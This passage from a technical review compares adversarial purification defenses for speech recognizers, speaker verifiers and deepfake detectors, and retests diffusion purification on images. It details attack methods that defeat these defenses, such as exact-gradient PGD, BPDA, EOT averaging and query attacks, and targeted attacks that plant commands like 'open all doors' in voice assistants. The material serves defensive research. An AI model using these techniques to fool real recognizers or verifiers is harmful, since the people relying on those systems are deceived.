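The oldest result, from 2021, is now mostly of historical interest. Sreeram and colleagues tested their perceptual-loss denoiser against Kenansville, an untargeted attack that removes sound instead of adding it. The attack splits the speech into frequency components and discards every component weaker than a threshold, without using the recognizer's gradients. The table gives word error rates for a DeepSpeech recognizer on about five hours of LibriSpeech. A lower signal-to-noise ratio means the attack removed more of the speech.

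| Front end | 10 dB | 15 dB | 20 dB | 25 dB | 30 dB | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.38% | 56.53% | 27.69% | 14.81% | 11.35% | 9.92% |
| MP3 compression | 85.19% | 62.59% | 36.22% | 22.74% | 17.08% | 13.08% |
| Denoiser before fine-tuning | 70.42% | 43.46% | 21.73% | 13.81% | 11.17% | 9.99% |
| Denoiser with perceptual loss | 71.31% | 42.04% | 19.93% | 12.59% | 10.82% | 10.03% |

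At 20 dB, the attack added 17.8 percentage points of error, and the fine-tuned denoiser removed 7.8 of those points. The denoiser removed less than half of the added error at every attack strength. This modest gain may be because a network trained to subtract noise has no direct way to restore missing components. MP3 compression increased the error at every strength.

Targeted attacks on whole sentences are a harder test. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) put AudioPure's pretrained DiffWave model in front of a later version of DeepSpeech. They attacked 900 sentences from Common Voice, a crowdsourced speech collection, using Carlini and Wagner's method with up to 5,000 iterations. The attack had to make DeepSpeech transcribe the short sentences as "open all doors", the medium ones as "switch off internet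 connection", and the long ones as a restaurant booking for sixteen people. The table gives the results for the 300 long sentences. Character accuracy is 100% minus the character error rate.

| Purification step | Attacker's exact phrase | Character accuracy, clean | Character accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 94.33% | 86.07% | 24.67% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 73.99% | 35.58% |
| 2 | 0% | 64.84% | 40.05% |
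| 4 | 0% | 52.16% | 44.90% |
| 5 | 0% | 47.46% | 44.39% |

From step 2 onwards, the attacker's exact phrase never appeared, whatever the sentence length, and Kühne and colleagues conclude that two steps completely defend against the attack. They counted a transcript with one wrong letter as a failed attack, so their conclusion holds only if the attacker needs the exact phrase. The purifier mostly failed to recover the speaker's own words. At step 5, the clean and attacked sentences scored within about three points of each other, so the purifier had removed nearly all of the attack's effect, but it had also corrupted more than half of a clean transcript.

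WavePurifier did much better on a similar task. Guo and colleagues took 100 sentences of about five seconds from the read-speech collection TIMIT and attacked each separately with Carlini and Wagner's method, Qin and colleagues' masked attack, and SpecPatch, which adds a patch to the spectrogram. After purification, the average character error rates were about 10%, 5% and 20%, respectively. Guo and colleagues counted a purification as successful if it left an error rate below 25%. WavePurifier succeeded on 98%, 100% and 100% of the recordings. None of the five signal-processing methods they tried succeeded on more than 64%.

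Two details make this result less impressive. First, Guo and colleagues chose the purification steps by searching for the best values on examples of the same three attacks. They fitted only three numbers, so overfitting is probably mild, but the purification strength is certainly tuned to these attacks. Second, for the Carlini–Wagner attack, the diffusion model at its best setting left an error rate of 20.7%, and a conventional noise-reduction algorithm at the end of the pipeline then cut it to about 10%.

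Differences in training data probably explain more of the gap between the two studies than the choice between waveforms and spectrograms does. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their model on clean speech, whereas the public DiffWave model was probably trained only on one-second recordings of digits.

### Speaker verification

In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, Bai, Zhang and Li (2023) introduced DAP and compared it with simpler defenses on 1,000 verification trials. They attacked ECAPA-TDNN with PGD and BIM, a closely related gradient attack, using 50 steps for each and perturbations about 40 dB below the speech. They trained one version of DAP for 1,000 iterations and another for 80,000. The table gives equal error rates.

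| Front end | Genuine recordings | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 91.68% | 92.13% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.002 | 1.16% | 23.19% | 6.58% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.005 | 1.55% | 5.61% | 2.90% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 2.28% | 3.73% | 2.48% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 3.68% | 4.76% | 3.87% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.05 | 9.73% | 9.52% | 9.73% |
| DAP, 1,000 iterations | 2.51% | 3.34% | 2.32% |
| DAP, 80,000 iterations | 1.25% | 7.09% | 2.07% |

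The paper concludes that DAP outperforms the other purifiers, but it beats noise of 0.01 only narrowly. In a further experiment with 10 to 100 attack steps, the noise had lower error than DAP in six of eight tests on ECAPA-TDNN but higher error in all eight on another verifier, Fast-ResNet34. The longer training halved DAP's error on genuine speech but doubled its error under PGD. A network that reproduces its input more faithfully may also reproduce more of the perturbation.

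DAP's clear advantage is sound quality. Its PESQ score was 3.12, compared with 1.56 for added noise. When five listeners compared 50 purified samples with the originals, they heard no difference in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%.

Bai and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 4,000 trials and a perturbation limit of about 0.0009 per sample. The table gives equal error rates on genuine recordings and on recordings attacked with 50 steps of MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD with momentum. The last column gives the success rate of FAKEBOB, an attack that needs only the verifier's scores. SpeechTokenizer, DAC and AcademiCodec are neural codecs, which compress and then decompress the recording.

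| Front end | Genuine recordings | MI-FGSM | FAKEBOB success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | 76.60% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.005 | 2.20% | 4.75% | 4.07% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 3.13% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 4.35% | 5.30% | 2.53% |
| AudioPure, t* = 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% | 2.87% |
| DAP | 1.65% | 28.15% | 6.40% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 9.85% | 5.67% |
| DAC | 1.70% | 18.85% | 3.33% |
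| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 8.65% | 2.40% |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75% | 4.45% | 3.40% |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40% | 4.10% | 2.40% |

AudioPure and plain noise of 0.01 are nearly equal in every column. Half of the 4,000 trials use genuine speakers and half use impostors, so a difference of 0.05 percentage points in the equal error rate is one trial in 2,000.

DAP does far worse here than in its own 2023 paper. The two papers share a lead author but describe the system differently. In the 2023 paper, DAP adds noise to the attacked recording and then denoises it, while in the 2026 paper it denoises the attacked recording directly. If the retrained version did skip adding noise, that could explain much of the drop.

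More attack steps did not make this test much stricter. Increasing MI-FGSM from 10 steps to 200 raised the verifier's error from 26.70% to 81.20% without a defense, but only from 3.05% to 3.85% with AudioPure. With DAP, the attack was weaker at 200 steps than at 50. The extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the undefended verifier, which does not necessarily make it more effective when a purifier is added.

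### The noise without the denoiser

Since plain noise matched AudioPure, Bai and colleagues tested AudioPure's components. They ran the full method, then forward noising alone, and then only the scaling factor √ᾱ_t that forward noising applies to the signal. The attack was 50-step MI-FGSM against the verifier without the purifier.

| Step t* | Full, genuine | Full, attacked | Noising alone, genuine | Noising alone, attacked | Scaling alone, genuine | Scaling alone, attacked |
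|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% | 2.80% | 4.05% | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% | 4.15% | 4.90% | 1.25% | 69.35% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% | 5.70% | 5.95% | 1.25% | 69.35% |

Scaling alone changes nothing, which confirms that at these early steps forward noising does not work by shrinking the perturbation.

At step 1, noise alone lowers the error by 65.3 percentage points, and the denoiser lowers it by another 0.2, or four trials in 2,000. At step 3, the denoiser makes the verifier worse on both genuine and attacked speech. Most of the remaining error occurs even without an attack, since AudioPure has an error of 2.90% on genuine recordings.

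The denoiser's small contribution is unsurprising, because AudioPure's output at t* = 1 is little more than the input plus noise. On attacked recordings, AudioPure's output and the input plus noise have the same intelligibility score, 0.871, and similar predicted listener ratings, 1.119 and 1.113.

Adding noise also works nearly as well as purification for detecting attacks by the change in the verifier's score, a method similar to DGAP's gate. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean recordings, Bai and colleagues caught 94.75% of 50-step PGD attacks with AudioPure, 94.55% with noise of 0.01 and 96.60% with PnP-Diff. Kühne and colleagues applied the same idea to transcripts, flagging a sentence if purification changed more than 57% of its characters. They caught 94% to 98% of the attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of clean sentences, far too many for a voice assistant.

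Against stored attacks on speaker verification, then, the protection comes mainly from the noise, and AudioPure's denoiser adds little. The ablation does not establish how much the denoiser helps against an attacker who includes it when computing the attack. Against that attacker, plain noise had four times AudioPure's error.

### Deepfake detection

Noise is a much weaker defense for a deepfake detector. Kayhan and Yan compared DGAP with nine other defenses on three detectors, using 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings. They used three attacks: PGD with an L∞ limit, PGD with an L2 limit, and Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The "attacked" columns below show the equal error rate averaged over these attacks. DiffPure here is DGAP's spectrogram diffusion model applied to every recording at one strength.

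| Front end | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked | Res-TSSDNet, clean | Res-TSSDNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 52.6% | 1.3% | 22.7% | 2.2% | 48.7% |
| Quantization | 4.1% | 5.5% | 2.2% | 14.6% | 8.3% | 28.1% |
| Downsampling | 2.7% | 16.0% | 2.7% | 26.8% | 3.0% | 31.5% |
| Low-pass filter | 2.1% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 21.2% | 4.5% | 32.5% |
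| Band-pass filter | 2.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 15.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% |
| Linear predictive coding | 2.8% | 37.5% | 1.8% | 20.9% | 4.5% | 46.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 9.8% | 26.9% | 1.7% | 22.6% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 14.4% | 20.9% | 1.8% | 22.3% | 21.6% | 27.4% |
| DiffPure | 4.1% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 25.2% |
| WavePurifier | 3.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 23.7% |
| DGAP | 1.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 18.8% |

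Quantization, which rounds the samples to coarser values, beats both fixed-strength diffusion purifiers on average on AASIST, and it raises error on clean audio by about the same amount. On Res-TSSDNet it beats even DGAP against both PGD attacks, with error rates of 17.43% and 12.71% compared with DGAP's 19.37% and 15.68%. But against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same detector, its error rate is 54.29%, higher than the 38.47% with no defense.

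Several other simple defenses also increase the error. On RawGAT-ST, the error under the Carlini–Wagner attack is 20.70% with no defense. It rises to 33.51% with downsampling, 23.66% with a low-pass filter, 37.92% with Gaussian noise and 36.98% with randomized smoothing. Kayhan and Yan argue that when the attack's remaining effect is already small, a fixed distortion destroys more of the evidence of synthesis than of the perturbation.

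The diffusion purifiers are the most consistent across detectors. The denoiser probably helps here, because noise followed by denoising does much better than noise alone on AASIST and RawGAT-ST. This comparison is less controlled than the ablation for speaker verification, since the diffusion model adds its noise to a spectrogram and the noise strengths do not match. Still, a verifier can recognize a voice through slight noise, while a detector that relies on faint synthesis artifacts needs a purifier that restores them or leaves them intact. DGAP leads partly because it leaves most clean recordings unchanged. It was also tuned on the same three kinds of attack.

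### Queries and transferred attacks

An attacker without the model's parameters can estimate the gradient from the model's scores. FAKEBOB submits many slightly altered copies of a recording, measures how each alteration changes the score, and combines the results into a direction for the next step. In Bai and colleagues' test, the perturbation was louder than in the gradient-based attacks, with the recordings averaging 25 dB above it. Every purifier cut the attack's success rate from 76.60% to 6.40% or less. The attack appears to have queried the verifier without a purifier, so this is another test with stored recordings.

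Wu and colleagues list FAKEBOB among their adaptive attacks, so its queries presumably went through each defense. They allowed 200 iterations with 200 samples each, or about 40,000 queries per recording. Accuracy under attack was 21% for the undefended digit classifier, 16% to 24% with simple filters and smoothing, 86% with AudioPure, and 92% for an adversarially trained classifier. No other attack in their main comparison had adversarial training beating AudioPure. Query attacks can account for a purifier without knowing its design, but random noise in the purifier makes each answer less reliable, so the 86% may partly reflect a poor gradient estimate.

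A transferred attack can get through even without queries. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, designed one against the front ends that convert speech into representations for recognizers and language models. Their attack, T-SemAttack, minimizes

Σ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ)),

where each fₖ is one of four feature extractors, among them the encoder of the Whisper recognizer, and cos is the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and the attacked recording. Further terms keep the perturbation small and hide it by auditory masking. The attacker uses neither the target recognizer nor the purifier.

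Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on nine recognizers, including commercial systems they had no inside access to, and report that it stayed effective after denoising and audio transformations. On HuBERT, one of the four feature extractors, with no purifier, the attack produced a word error rate of 193%, compared with 10% for Gaussian noise of equal energy, so random noise can't explain the damage. A perturbation that has to work on several encoders at once probably depends less on the details of any one of them and is therefore harder for a purifier to disrupt.

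Low error rates against stored attacks on a single model therefore may not extend to every attacker who ignores the purifier. They show that the purifier disrupts perturbations fitted closely to one model, which would protect a service against old attack files. Other perturbations within the budget may still succeed, and these error rates are a poor guide to which purifier would best resist an attacker who searches for them.

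### The cost on clean audio

A purifier that processes every recording also damages the clean ones. In speaker verification, it hides details of the voice. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a high-frequency component of the speech almost disappears after most purifiers. AudioPure raises the error on genuine recordings from 1.25% to 2.90% at step 1 and to 6.40% at step 3, about five times the original rate.

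Whether that is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. If p is the share of trials under attack, and the equal error rate stands in for the overall error, AudioPure at step 1 breaks even when

1.25(1 − p) + 69.35p = 2.90(1 − p) + 3.85p,

which gives p ≈ 0.025. Unless about one trial in 40 is an attack, AudioPure causes more errors than it prevents. For PnP-Diff the figure is about one in 130. A bank may accept the trade at much lower rates, because letting in an impostor costs it more than asking a customer to try again.

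When the audio goes to a deepfake detector, purification removes traces of synthesis instead, and past a certain point it helps the attacker by making fakes look more genuine. On the recordings that Kayhan and Yan set aside for tuning, AASIST's error on clean audio was 1.90% when everything was purified at step 160 and 6.30% at step 280.

The effect on transcripts varies more. Sreeram and colleagues' denoiser raised the word error rate on clean speech by only 0.11 points. In Kühne and colleagues' tests, one step of the DiffWave purifier lowered DeepSpeech's character accuracy on long sentences by 12 points. But when Bai and colleagues ran 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings through AudioPure at the same step, Whisper's word error rate fell from 3.88% to 3.20%. Plain noise also gave 3.20%, while PnP-Diff with its own denoiser, which sounded best, raised the rate to 4.83%. The drop is too small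 to suggest that noise helps recognition in general. The recognizer probably explains most of the difference between the DeepSpeech and Whisper results, since Whisper tolerates a level of noise that DeepSpeech does not, though the speech collections also differ.

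## Attacks through denoisers, enhancement networks and GANs

An attacker who has the weights of a denoiser or vocoder can differentiate through it as easily as through the model behind it. Most purifiers of this kind then lose nearly all the protection they give against stored attacks. The main exception is a denoiser trained against this attacker. GAN purifiers are harder to differentiate, but attackers have found a way around this on images. Diffusion-based enhancement has resisted these attacks better, though only in a short test.

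### Seven attack steps or 500

Joshi and colleagues put their TasNet denoiser in front of a Conformer, a speech recognizer that combines convolution with attention, and attacked the first 100 recordings of LibriSpeech's clean test set. For each recording, they chose a target phrase of similar length and ran PGD through the denoiser and recognizer together, with exact gradients. Each step moved a sample by a fifth of the budget. The table gives word error rates at an L∞ budget of 0.01, about 20 dB below speech with an amplitude of 0.1. All systems except the first add Gaussian noise of 0.001 to the input.

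| System | Clean | 7 steps, true text | 500 steps, true text | 500 steps, attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.53% | 63.63% | 97.81% | 40.71% |
| Noise only | 4.78% | 65.68% | 101.41% | 16.37% |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 4.63% | 40.61% | 94.05% | 55.40% |
| Fine-tuned recognizer, no denoiser | 4.97% | 40.42% | 68.84% | 91.07% |
| Denoiser and recognizer fine-tuned together | 5.17% | 12.19% | 62.36% | 97.94% |
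| Denoiser fine-tuned, recognizer frozen | 5.70% | 10.29% | 25.40% | 100.05% |

Against a seven-step attack, the denoiser trained on stored attacks appears to prevent about a third of the errors. After 500 steps, its error rate against the true text is 94.05%, hardly better than with no defense. Five steps in the same direction are enough to reach the perturbation limit, so a seven-step attack has only two left for corrections. The two systems with a fine-tuned denoiser are also within two points of each other after seven steps but 37 points apart after 500.

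The denoiser does more to block the target phrase. At a budget of 0.1 and after 500 steps, it raised the error rate against the attacker's text from 16.47% to 71.96%. This makes it harder to plant a command in a voice assistant, but the transcript still contains almost nothing that the speaker said.

Even with 500 steps, the attack was probably not the strongest possible. Adding a little noise should make the attacker's task harder, yet it brought the output closer to the attacker's text, lowering the error rate against that text from 40.71% to 16.37%. With such large steps, PGD may have been overshooting better solutions, and the noise may have helped it escape a poor one. If so, a better-tuned attack would also do more damage to the defended systems.

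### Training the denoiser against its own attacker

None of the stored attacks had to get past a denoiser, so Joshi and colleagues added a second round of training on fresh attacks against the joined system. With the recognizer f frozen, they looked for the denoiser parameters φ that minimize

E[ max J(f(g_φ(x + δ)), y) ], with the maximum taken over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

J is the recognizer's loss on the correct transcript y. The inner maximization is an adaptive attack on the current denoiser, and PGD approximates this maximization. The outer minimization then adjusts φ to reduce the loss under that attack, and the next attack is computed against the new φ.

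This is the ordinary adversarial training objective for the combined network f(g_φ(·)), except that only the front part, g_φ, is updated. The denoiser's original loss used the clean waveform x as the target. Now any output will do if the recognizer transcribes it correctly, whether or not it sounds like the original, and the loss is high when the output contains a residue to which the recognizer is very sensitive.

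The result was by far the best in the study. At a budget of 0.01, the error rate after 500 steps was 25.40% against the true text and about 100% against the attacker's. Joshi and colleagues describe fine-tuning the recognizer on seven-step attacks with budgets between 0.0001 and 0.02, and they presumably used the same range for the denoiser. At a budget of 0.1, outside that range, the protection mostly disappeared. The error rate against the true text was 82.84%, although the attack still failed to produce the attacker's phrase, with an error rate of 93.23%. The paper reports an average improvement of 45 points, which is the mean of a 72-point gain at 0.01 and an 18-point gain at 0.1.

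Joshi and colleagues froze the recognizer because adversarial fine-tuning can overfit it to attacked speech and harm its performance on clean speech. But the frozen version was slightly worse on clean speech than the version in which both networks were trained, and more robust to attacks. They don't explain why it was more robust. A recognizer that is trained too may learn to withstand seven-step attacks in ways that don't help against longer ones, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

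Like other purifiers, the fine-tuned denoiser leaves the recognizer unchanged, but it loses some of their other practical benefits. Training it requires the recognizer's gradients and freshly generated attacks, and its protection depends on the attack budgets used in training. Joshi and colleagues did not test it with a second recognizer. With the denoiser, the system also makes about a quarter more errors on clean speech than it does undefended.

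The 25.40% error rate comes only from attacks that steered the transcript toward a chosen phrase, so errors against the true text were a side effect. An attacker who only wanted to ruin the transcript would maximize J directly, as the training objective does, and could probably push the error rate higher.

### Vocoders and autoencoders under two kinds of gradient

In their 2021 study of speaker recognition, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues attacked the same purifiers with both approximate and exact gradients. The task was to identify which of 40 LibriSpeech speakers was talking, and the test set had 1,283 recordings. They computed the approximate gradients with BPDA, replacing the purifier with the identity function in the backward pass, and the exact gradients by backpropagating through the speaker model and the purifier to the waveform. The table gives accuracy under BIM at two L∞ budgets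 and under a Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Front end | Gradient through the purifier | Clean | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Defense-GAN | BPDA | 95.9% | 23.6% | 2.8% | 60.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | BPDA | 90.8% | 71.4% | 34.2% | 71.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | exact | 91.6% | 22.3% | 4.1% | 52.5% |
| Vocoder | BPDA | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
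| Vocoder | exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Noise of 0.2 | exact | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Noise of 0.2, then vocoder | exact | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 92.8% |

At a budget of 0.01, the vocoder looks almost perfect when the attack uses BPDA, but accuracy is only 0.8% when it uses exact gradients. Extra steps did not make up for BPDA's poor gradient. Accuracy stayed above 99% under attacks of 50 and 100 steps, which evidently also used BPDA.

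BPDA probably fails here because a vocoder discards the phase of its input and generates its own. The output sounds like the input, but its waveform can be shifted by half a cycle at a given frequency. Raising an output sample may then require lowering the matching input sample, in which case BPDA's identity approximation gives the attacker a gradient with the wrong sign. The autoencoder works on spectrograms, where output and input match more closely, and BPDA was much more effective against it.

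Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 2.8% even though the group attacked it only with BPDA. To keep clean accuracy above 90%, they had to mix the GAN's spectrogram with the original in equal parts. Half of the attacker's change therefore reached the speaker model directly, and BPDA's identity approximation gives the correct derivative for that half. When the GAN's spectrogram made up three quarters of the mix, clean accuracy dropped to 72%.

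The paper recommends noise followed by the vocoder and reports average accuracy of 93% under attack, using BPDA. Averaged over the same attacks with exact gradients, where these apply, accuracy is about 76%. Noise alone also did better than noise with the vocoder at every budget up to 0.01. But noise of 0.2 is 6 dB louder than speech with an amplitude of 0.1, and the figures in the table come from a speaker model the group fine-tuned on noisy recordings. With the original model, the same noise gave 87.3% accuracy on clean recordings and 82.2% at a BIM budget of 0.01. The paper also describes no averaging over noise draws during the attack, so accuracy with noise may be high partly because the attacker's gradients were exact for one draw and wrong for the next.

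Speaker verification was harder to defend. The group used exact gradients throughout, on about 37,000 trials from VoxCeleb1, a collection of speech from online videos. At a BIM budget of 0.0001, the vocoder cut the equal error rate from 48.89% to 23.98%. At 0.001, the rate was 50% with or without the vocoder. Adding noise of 0.1 lowered the rate at that budget to 27.89%, but raised the error on clean recordings from 2.20% to 21.29%.

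### Getting around the search in Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN replaces an image with the nearest one that its generator G can produce, and its developers reported about 96% accuracy on handwritten digits under attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues first searched the generator's own outputs for adversarial examples, and found images G(z) that were close to a real digit but that the classifier misread. If Defense-GAN always found the nearest image, it would return these unchanged, and its accuracy would be 0%. In practice, its search was imperfect and tended to land on a slightly different image, which the classifier often got right. They then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%.

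Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, completed the attack in a later revision of their paper by allowing for the search's mistakes. Their method looks for the latent code

ẑ = argmax E[ L(f(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂), y) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051.

Here τ is Gaussian noise, so σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ is a shift of fixed length in a random direction, and L is a loss that grows as the classifier's output moves toward a wrong digit. Averaging over the shifts is a form of EOT. It leads to an image whose neighbors are also misclassified, so the attack depends less on exactly where the search ends. The attacker needs exact gradients of G and f, but not of the search. The attack reduced accuracy to 3%, or to 5% with the search settings that Defense-GAN's developers had recommended.

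Jalal and colleagues allowed fairly large perturbations. As they write the limit, the L2 distance can reach 784 × 0.0051 ≈ 4.0, compared with 1.5 in their tests of digit classifiers elsewhere in the paper. They used the larger limit to match the earlier attack, so the fall from 55% to 3% is a fair comparison, but it does not measure how well Defense-GAN would resist smaller perturbations.

The published tests of speech versions are much weaker. In their 2020 paper on the class-conditional GAN, Esmaeilpour and colleagues report a word error rate of 5.37% after purification for Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, but they computed the attack without the GAN. In a closing remark, they say that BPDA was effective and that, to get back to roughly the same error rates, the defense's search needed 2.37 times as many steps for DeepSpeech and 3.12 times as many for Lingvo, another recognizer.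 They don't give the error rates before the extra steps or describe a new attack on the longer search.

A year later, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021), in *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems*, tested a more stable generator with three recognizers and six attacks, four white-box and two black-box. The defense did about equally well against both groups, and they concluded that it does not depend on the attack scenario. But "white-box" here means access to the recognizer, and they describe all six attacks as aimed at the recognizer, so the comparison is between two kinds of attack that don't account for the purifier. They also criticize filters for obscuring gradients, although their own purifier runs an iterative search that obscures them at least as much.

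The natural test for these systems would be to search the generator's outputs, as Jalal and colleagues did. This search might be harder for speech, because the attacker needs an output close to the real recording and speech generators tend to produce overly smooth spectrograms.

### Making the enhancement network itself fail

An attacker can also target the purifier alone. If the enhancement network turns speech into gibberish, no recognizer behind it can recover the words. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, did this to four public models, including Demucs, the architecture that Sreeram and colleagues had used as a defense.

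They used short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), a differentiable score of how understandable a recording is, as the loss. Squared error worked badly because an attack could raise it just by getting the network to leave the background noise in. To hide the perturbation, they computed an auditory masking threshold for every time and frequency, lowered it by 12 dB, and after each gradient step scaled down any part of the perturbation that exceeded it. Each attack ran for about an hour on an NVIDIA L40S graphics card. The table gives the change in STOI from the network's input to its output, averaged over 20 recordings. Without an attack, the networks raise STOI by 0.044 on average.

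| Model | Parameters | Attack steps | Change in STOI under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | 33.5 million | 20,000 | −1.08 |
| FRCRN | 10.3 million | 5,000 | −0.99 |
| Full-SubNet+ | 8.7 million | 20,000 | −0.49 |
| MP-SENet | 2.3 million | 10,000 | −1.25 |

The attacks worked on noisy and echoing recordings and on nearly clean ones, with background noise 70 dB below the speech. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers listened to examples made with an even stricter masking limit, from every model except Full-SubNet+. They could transcribe almost nothing from the attacked outputs, while the attacked inputs remained reasonably intelligible. When asked to tell an attacked input from the original, they were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

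Full-SubNet+ scored better because its gradients were unusable. During the attack, their norm often grew to 10³⁰ or more, which made the calculation numerically unstable. Schwarzer and colleagues don't count this as real robustness, since an attacker could probably work around it.

Schwarzer and colleagues found some limits to these attacks. An attack computed for one model left the other three working normally, so the attacker needs the weights of the network in use. Perturbations meant to work on any sentence did little damage when they were inaudible. Adding Gaussian noise to the input gave partial protection, but only at levels that also hurt normal performance, and they did not test an attacker who adapts to the noise. They suggest switching at random between several enhancement models, which nobody has tested in this setting. An attacker with access to all the models could average the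 gradients over them, as with any other randomized defense.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tried to make the networks output a different sentence by the same speaker, which was much harder than destroying the original words. The STOI score against the target sentence often exceeded 0.5, but listeners heard at most a faint robotic trace of that sentence.

Makarov and colleagues did get whole new sentences out of enhancement networks, but with more audible perturbations. They compared direct mapping, complex masking and the diffusion model SGMSE+, all with the same backbone. For 100 pairs of recordings from EARS-WHAM-v2, a collection of noisy speech, they searched for a perturbation that would make the network turn the first recording into the second. They limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 10 on the STFT coefficients and set a tolerance for how far it could exceed the masking threshold.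 The table gives the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, measured with the Whisper recognizer, so a low value means the attack worked. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the original recording with the perturbation.

| Network | WER, no limits | Signal-to-noise ratio, no limits | WER, budget 10 and 20 dB tolerance | Signal-to-noise ratio, same limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | 2% | −2.9 dB | 20% | 12.9 dB |
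| Complex mask | n/a | n/a | 23% | 12.9 dB |
| Diffusion | 47% | −11.0 dB | 80% | 7.9 dB |

A tolerance of 20 dB lets the perturbation rise well above the masking threshold, so many listeners would notice it. When Makarov and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, the error rate for direct mapping rose to 137% and the attack failed. It also failed when they kept the 20 dB tolerance and cut the L2 budget to 3. An attacker can silence a speaker with a perturbation that people rarely notice, but replacing the speech with chosen words has so far required an audible one.

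### How far diffusion enhancement was tested

In the same study, the diffusion model was clearly harder to steer. Under the same limits, its output was further from the attacker's sentence, and the perturbation was louder. Makarov and colleagues attribute this partly to the random noise the model adds at each reverse step, and conclude that diffusion models are inherently robust.

Their gradients were accurate because they backpropagated through all 25 reverse steps, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. But they don't mention using EOT, so each attack step apparently used the gradient from a single random run. The optimizer's momentum of 0.4 blends in earlier gradients, but their weights shrink so fast that this amounts to averaging about two runs.

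To measure the effect of randomness, they froze the noise so that every run was identical. This helped the unlimited attack, whose error rate fell from 47% to 27%. The rate for direct mapping was still much lower, at 2%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the gap. The number of reverse steps also mattered. With fresh noise on each run, the error rate was 22% for 15 steps and 57% for 35. A longer chain may be more robust, or its gradient may be harder to follow.

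The attack without limits suggests that the problem was poor optimization. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can subtract the whole recording and put the target sentence in its place, with a little background noise if necessary. An enhancement model should pass that sentence through almost unchanged, giving an error rate near zero. If the two recordings are equally loud, this swap needs a perturbation about 1.4 times as large as the recording, or a signal-to-noise ratio of about −3 dB. The attack on direct mapping ended at almost exactly that ratio. The attack on the diffusion model ended with a perturbation 3.5 times as large as the recording and still got nearly half the words wrong, so it missed a much better solution.

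The attack ran for only 150 iterations, with the same step size for all three networks. Schwarzer and colleagues used between 5,000 and 20,000. Running that many on a 25-step diffusion model, with several noise draws for each, would take a lot of compute. Without such a test, though, the 80% under the limits is evidence about this attack more than about the model.

More noise did not make SGMSE+ safer either. Makarov and colleagues trained versions with different maximum noise levels, and the unlimited attack's error rate fell from 69% at a level of 0.3 to 47% at 0.5 and 28% at 0.7. Unlike AudioPure, SGMSE+ gives its network the attacked recording as an extra input at every reverse step, so the attacker can still influence the output however much noise is added.

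## How image researchers retested diffusion purification

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under an adaptive attack. Later groups attacked the same purifier with better gradients and reduced its accuracy to about 46%. When they also let the attacker try many random purifications of each image, accuracy fell to 17%. These retests are much more thorough than anything published for audio.

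Nearly all of these retests use an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each color value of a pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The protected model is usually a standard image classifier, either WideResNet-28-10 or the larger WideResNet-70-16.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 reverse steps, and each one runs a deep U-Net. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, put the total at thousands of layers. To backpropagate through the whole purifier, the attacker starts from the gradient of the loss L at the purified image and carries it back one step at a time:

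∇L at x_t = A_tᵀ · (∇L at x_{t−1})

A_t = (1/√(1 − β_t)) · (I − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ∂ε_θ/∂x_t).

Here x_t is the image at step t, and the other symbols mean the same as in the reverse formula for audio. Multiplying the gradient at step t* by √ᾱ_t* gives the gradient for the attacked image.

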